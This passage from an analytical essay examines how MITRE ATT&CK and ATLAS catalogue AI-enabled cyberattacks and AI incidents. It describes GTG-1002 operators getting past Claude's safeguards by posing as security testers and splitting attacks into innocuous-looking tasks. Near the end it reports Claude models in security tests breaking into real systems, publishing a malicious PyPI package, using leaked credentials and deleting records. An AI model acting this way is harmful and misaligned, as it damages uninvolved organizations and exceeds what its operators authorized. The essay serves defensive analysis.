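The rise from 33% to 56% is open to some doubt, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The techniques also changed little between the two halves of the year. Use of AI for account discovery, which usually happens inside a network, rose by 8.9% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%, but the most common techniques and the median of 16 stayed about the same. Guru and colleagues say the growth was concentrated in harmful activities such as lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (scripts that give an attacker remote control of a web server), but only 54 accounts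 used AI for lateral movement in the whole year. If the accounts were evenly divided between the two halves, the rise amounts to about 94 accounts, so most of it must have come from other activities.

The finding that lateral movement is the strongest marker of a high-risk actor may also be partly circular. The 54 accounts with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. But Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, and they do not make clear whether that weight feeds into an account's score. If it does, these accounts score higher partly because lateral movement itself raises the score. Guru and colleagues did check the effect of technical skill by removing it from the score, which barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96). Doing the same for the techniques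 would show whether the finding is circular.

All 832 accounts also belonged to people whom one company, Anthropic, caught and knew enough about to classify, so the sample leaves out hackers who ran a model on their own hardware and those Anthropic never noticed. The 6.5% for lateral movement could be too low if people who can move through a network undetected are also good at hiding from Anthropic. The safest conclusion is probably that most of the hackers Anthropic caught wanted help with malware.

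### GTG-1002

One espionage campaign shows how little can be learned from counting techniques. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

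The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They had built *scaffolding*, meaning code and tools around the model that let it act over many steps. The scaffolding split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to several instances of Claude, kept track of the results and moved the attack to its next stage. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs such as network scanners and password crackers.

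In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit for it and use it to get in. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets, authorized the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take, so this case differs from incidents where an agent does harm with no malicious operator. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

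Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques across 13 tactics for GTG-1002. Dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more, yet GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100. In their view, it stood out because its scaffolding let the model chain the steps together and decide what to do next.

ATT&CK records the campaign as C0062, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, from scanning the targets to creating a backdoor account. The entry's summary mentions lateral movement, and Guru and colleagues name two techniques from that tactic, but MITRE lists none. This is probably because MITRE worked from Anthropic's public report, which does not say exactly how Claude moved between machines.

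The list also doesn't show that Claude ran commands without a person approving each one, which made the campaign unusual. One row records that the group obtained an AI tool (T1588.007), and another records that Claude wrote documentation of the attack (T1683). Both rows would be the same if a person had approved every command.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that no ATT&CK ID covered this kind of orchestration and that it was discussing the framework's future with MITRE. Version 20, released in October, does not seem to have added one. Rees marks three techniques as new in the first eight of version 20's 15 tactics: the two for prompt injection and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696). None of them is about an AI directing an attack.

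Orchestration would fit awkwardly in the matrix anyway, because it links the stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues suggest new categories that cut across the matrix. It might be simpler for MITRE to state on each campaign's page which decisions people made and which they left to the model.

### Share of the work and uplift

Version 20 of ATT&CK added another campaign in which AI did much of the work, a breach of Mexican government systems between December 2025 and February 2026 (C0064). SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that a single hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that assisted the investigation, says the hacker also used AI to find and target a water utility's industrial systems. MITRE cites the breach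 as an example of generated content because the hacker had Claude Code forge tax compliance certificates.

Figures like 75%, or the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, describe how the hacker and the model divided the work. They don't measure uplift, which depends on what the hacker could have done without the model. The uplift was small if the hacker could have typed the same commands a little more slowly, but very large if the hacker could not have broken into even one agency alone.

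Anthropic has since tried to judge uplift more directly. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. In one case, a Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer did. Such a group used to have to rework its malware itself after each new detection, which took time, and now the agents do that work. An ATT&CK mapping would not show the time saved, because the technique is the same however long the rewriting takes.

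In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens across over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says GTG-1002's way of operating has now spread to every class of actor it investigated, but it chose these cases because they were notable. It estimates that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, which is plausible but untested.

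### Finding the expensive step

Researchers at Google DeepMind instead start from the attack, and ask which of its steps demand the most time, effort or knowledge, and whether AI makes those steps easier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other breaches, and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They used breach timelines and experts' cost estimates to find the most demanding steps, then picked tests of the skills needed there. The aim is to track the cost of an attack much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

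AI can help a hacker more at a bottleneck than at an easier step. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole attack has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.146, chance of success. An AI that makes the first step certain to succeed raises this only to 0.162, while one that doubles the chance at the third step, to 0.4, doubles the total to 0.292. A hundred hackers might use AI for the first step and only five for the third, and those five could still gain the most. The same could be true of the few accounts in Anthropic's data that used AI for lateral movement.

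Real attackers can also retry a failed step. With three independent tries at the third step, the chance of passing it rises from 0.2 to 0.488, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.356, without any gain in skill. Scaffolding like GTG-1002's may help partly because it lets an agent keep trying with little effort from its operator. But each failed attempt also gives an alert defender another chance to catch the attacker.

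Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges and only 1 of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now outdated, but the method is still useful. Its weakness is that most of the tests measure whether a model solves a challenge, which does not directly show how much time or money a real attacker would save.

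MITRE's own tests, called OCCULT (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), combine multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods with simulated operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. Those questions test knowledge, but a hacker also has to apply that knowledge on a network that does not behave as expected.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tries to estimate actual harm from AI test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models that break attacks into ATT&CK steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how an AI with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Unlike Anthropic's mapping, the models compare risk with and without AI, though the figures for both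 cases are estimates.

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. Taking over one of its simulated company networks requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Developers have released stronger models since then. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded companies. On a poorly guarded network, a model like this would do almost the entire attack for an unskilled hacker, but would mainly save an expert time.

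## AI incidents with no outside attacker

The people behind GTG-1002 chose their targets and used Claude to attack them. AI systems can also do harm when nobody has attacked them or is using them to attack others. A chatbot may invent facts, or an agent may break into the wrong company's servers while working on a legitimate task. Such incidents are hard to classify with ATT&CK and ATLAS, which describe what adversaries do.

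### Attack reports and harm reports

MITRE accepts reports of accidents through AI Incident Sharing, which it launched in the fall of 2024. The program covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI-enabled systems (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report on a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted group that receives other organizations' reports.

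MITRE anonymizes the reports so that companies can share them without damaging their reputations, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024). The form has few required fields, which makes reporting easier but may leave analysts with too little detail. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the information worth sharing: the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The record is based on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging data about cyber threats. Because it includes a place for the attacker, the record suits accidents less well than attacks, regardless of the announced scope.

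The project that built the sharing site also adds case studies to ATLAS. One of its 2024 additions was ShadowRay. Attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing authorization check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads, to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues do not explain how a confidential report would become a public entry like this one, though MITRE could at least learn from such a report about a technique it had missed.

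It is unclear whether AI Incident Sharing is still active. Cunningham and Dotter do not mention it in their May 2026 review of the project, although they describe new ways to submit techniques and case studies to ATLAS. Sundar does not mention it in MITRE's research plan for 2026 either.

The US government has planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, through which organizations would warn each other of threats. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a CISA official described the plan as an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no known completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The IT industry's own center, IT-ISAC, had already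 responded by recommending the use of existing centers in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, whether or not anyone attacked. It began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one. McGregor, who helps run the database, chose the word "incidents" because "accidents" would exclude intended harms.

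Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post abuse, appears in both collections. The ATLAS entry is titled "Tay Poisoning", after what the users did to the bot, while the database's title describes the racist, sexist and anti-Semitic posts the public saw.

McGregor also points out that accident reports are politically harder to collect than attack reports, because safety data can become evidence in a product liability case. Companies already work together on security, and a hacked company is a victim. Even a voluntary program that welcomes both kinds of report will therefore probably receive mostly attack reports.

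### What a search for "attack" finds

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, searched the database for incidents that ATLAS had missed. They used keywords such as "attack" and checked the descriptions of the results. This gave 254 records from 2018 to 2024, but only 18 involved tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Removing duplicates left 12 incidents, none of which ATLAS had documented.

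Some of the 12 fit the catalogues well. For example, Foundjem and colleagues matched Tek Fog, an app that people in India reportedly used to hijack social media trends and take over inactive WhatsApp accounts, to four techniques, including Establish Accounts and Valid Accounts (logging in with a real user's account). Odder matches include the theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund called the DAO and an attack on fighters in Libya by a drone, possibly without a human operator. A search for "attack" will also find military attacks, which ATLAS was not designed to cover.

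The study also draws on research papers, and it lists several threats that it found missing from ATLAS, such as stealing commercial language models through their public interfaces and extracting training data that a model has memorized. Model stealing sounds close to ATLAS's Create Proxy AI Model technique, so part of the gap may be in the case studies more than in the techniques. All of these threats are attacks, which is what the study looked for, so it offers little evidence of how many accidents ATLAS leaves out.

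### Where accidents belong

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) objects that ATLAS focuses on malicious intent and largely excludes other failures, such as biased decisions and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler argues that these failures often carry higher operational risks than attacks, and proposes a nine-category classification that covers both.

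Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025, and all of them fitted its categories. Unreliable outputs, such as invented facts, accounted for 36 (27%), and these need no attacker. Another 81 (61%) were misuse, a broad category that includes deepfakes, disinformation and prompt injection, so most of the 133 incidents probably involved someone using AI in a way they shouldn't have. Huwyler suspects that bias and drift are more common than the count suggests because companies seldom disclose them, which may well be true but can't be confirmed from these data.

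A catalogue of attacks doesn't have to cover accidents, though. Drift has no goal and no sequence of steps, so it doesn't fit in any column of the matrix. An engineer trying to prevent drift needs to understand the model's data and would learn little from studying attackers' methods. NIST is making a similar division. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI misuse or malfunction, and plan separate guidance for each. They count reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, as a malfunction.

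The division makes sense for bias and drift but is less clear for an agent that hacks. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists three roles that AI can play in an incident: a target, a deceiver or a "force-multiplier". In the last two roles, the AI serves an attacker or a defender, but an agent that breaks into a system nobody asked it to attack serves neither.

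### When the model is the intruder

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests designed by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes all four and examines three in depth.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

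Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, and that the package's name was still unregistered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name, but needed an email address to open an account. It spent hundreds of steps looking for one, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the security company's live database.

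Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An unreleased research model attacked neighboring systems that belonged to strangers after the test environment shut down its target machine. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

ATT&CK has a reasonable label for most of these actions:

| Action | Model | Closest ATT&CK technique |
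|---|---|---|
| Registers an email address and a PyPI account | Mythos 5 | Establish Accounts |
| Publishes a malicious package for others to install | Mythos 5 | Supply Chain Compromise |
| Enters a database with leaked credentials | Mythos 5 | Valid Accounts |
| Scans the network addresses around its target | Research model | Active Scanning |
| Deletes a company's records | Opus 4.7 | Data Destruction |

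Data Destruction fits the last row better than File Deletion because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents.

ATLAS fits much less well, because its techniques are things an adversary does to an AI system. Nobody poisoned Claude's training data, copied the model or gave it a malicious prompt. Claude did its damage by using tools, but the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Invocation covers attackers who get an agent to use its tools on their behalf, and Claude's operators had given it a legitimate exercise. The victims were a software repository and several companies, and it made no difference whether they used AI.

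### Real or simulated?

Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has a category for how a model interpreted its environment, although these incidents differ most in that respect. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation but never tested this systematically.

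Anthropic investigated by replaying the transcripts with changes. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model stopped every time Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, compared with 5.5% of the time without one. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to describe it as real, but it continued at about the same rate. It stopped using its original route only after an explicit message that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

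Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. But during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labeled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and considers the model's behavior reckless. Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers the results inconclusive.

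These differences affect how to prevent a repeat. A clear list of permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, but it would probably not have been enough for Mythos 5, because reminders about scope quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

But a catalogue that recorded a model's beliefs would often get them wrong. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, and its findings may change the account again. It would be safer to record the evidence the model had and how it behaved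 when investigators changed that evidence.

### The case for cataloguing misaligned AI

A model is misaligned when it acts in ways its developers did not intend. Extending ATT&CK and ATLAS to such models makes sense if their harmful behavior recurs and leaves visible traces, and if analysts can describe it without knowing the motive behind it. These conditions broadly hold for hackers but less clearly for AI.

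The behavior seems to recur beyond the four incidents, which all came from one company's misconfigured tests and so could be a single accident repeated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An entry about this behavior could go out of date quickly, because a model's behavior can change with the next release, while hackers, as Pennington says, may keep their habits for a decade.

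A catalogue of past behavior also gives limited warning of new behavior. Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope, and its pre-release checks did not predict what happened. But the individual steps were familiar, so a defender prepared for malicious packages and stolen credentials would have been ready for much of what Mythos 5 did, even without foreseeing why a model would do it.

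The incidents left plenty of traces, but detecting them still depended on someone checking those traces. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic didn't discover the January Opus 4.6 incident until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

ATT&CK was not built to describe the evidence left by harm outside computer networks, such as prices and conversations. Anthropic mentions a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing, and Raunak and Cihon list AI systems that encourage users' delusions. Sundar describes a similar framework that MITRE has made for financial fraud, so the format can be used beyond networks. But fraud still involves an adversary with a goal, and there may be no such adversary when a chatbot flatters a delusional user.

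Analysts need to know only the goal of each stage, not the AI agent's overall motive, and they can often infer that goal from what the action achieves. They have more trouble determining whether the agent had permission. Mythos 5 was assigned to break into the fictional company, but breaking into the security company's database was an intrusion, and the same techniques could appear in both. Analysts can usually assume that a hacker had no permission, but an AI agent often has permission to access one system and not another.

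Network actions look alike whoever performs them, so an organization attacked from outside may not need to know whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. The security company needed to stop its scanner from leaking credentials whether the package came from Claude or from a criminal. This is a good reason to keep using ATT&CK for such incidents, and it weakens the case for a separate catalogue. The company running the agent has a harder problem, and ATT&CK helps it less, because the agent is already inside, uses ordinary tools and is allowed to do most of what it does.

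MITRE has worked on a similar problem with human employees. Its Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base records the techniques of insiders who turned against their organizations, including what Sundar calls "sequences of seemingly benign techniques". Zipping files is one such technique. To put these actions in context, MITRE adds "Observable Human Indicators", objective facts about the person. In 2026 it planned to study what other context distinguishes innocent uses of a technique from malicious ones.

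The same approach could work for AI agents, with different indicators: which systems the agent had permission to use, what evidence it had seen that they were real, and how recently someone had reminded it of the limits. It would need some adjustment because the knowledge base covers malicious insiders, while Claude was trying to finish its task. Investigators can also rerun a model from the moment before it went wrong and change one fact at a time, which they can't do with an employee. However, Anthropic warns that its replays could not perfectly reproduce the original tests.
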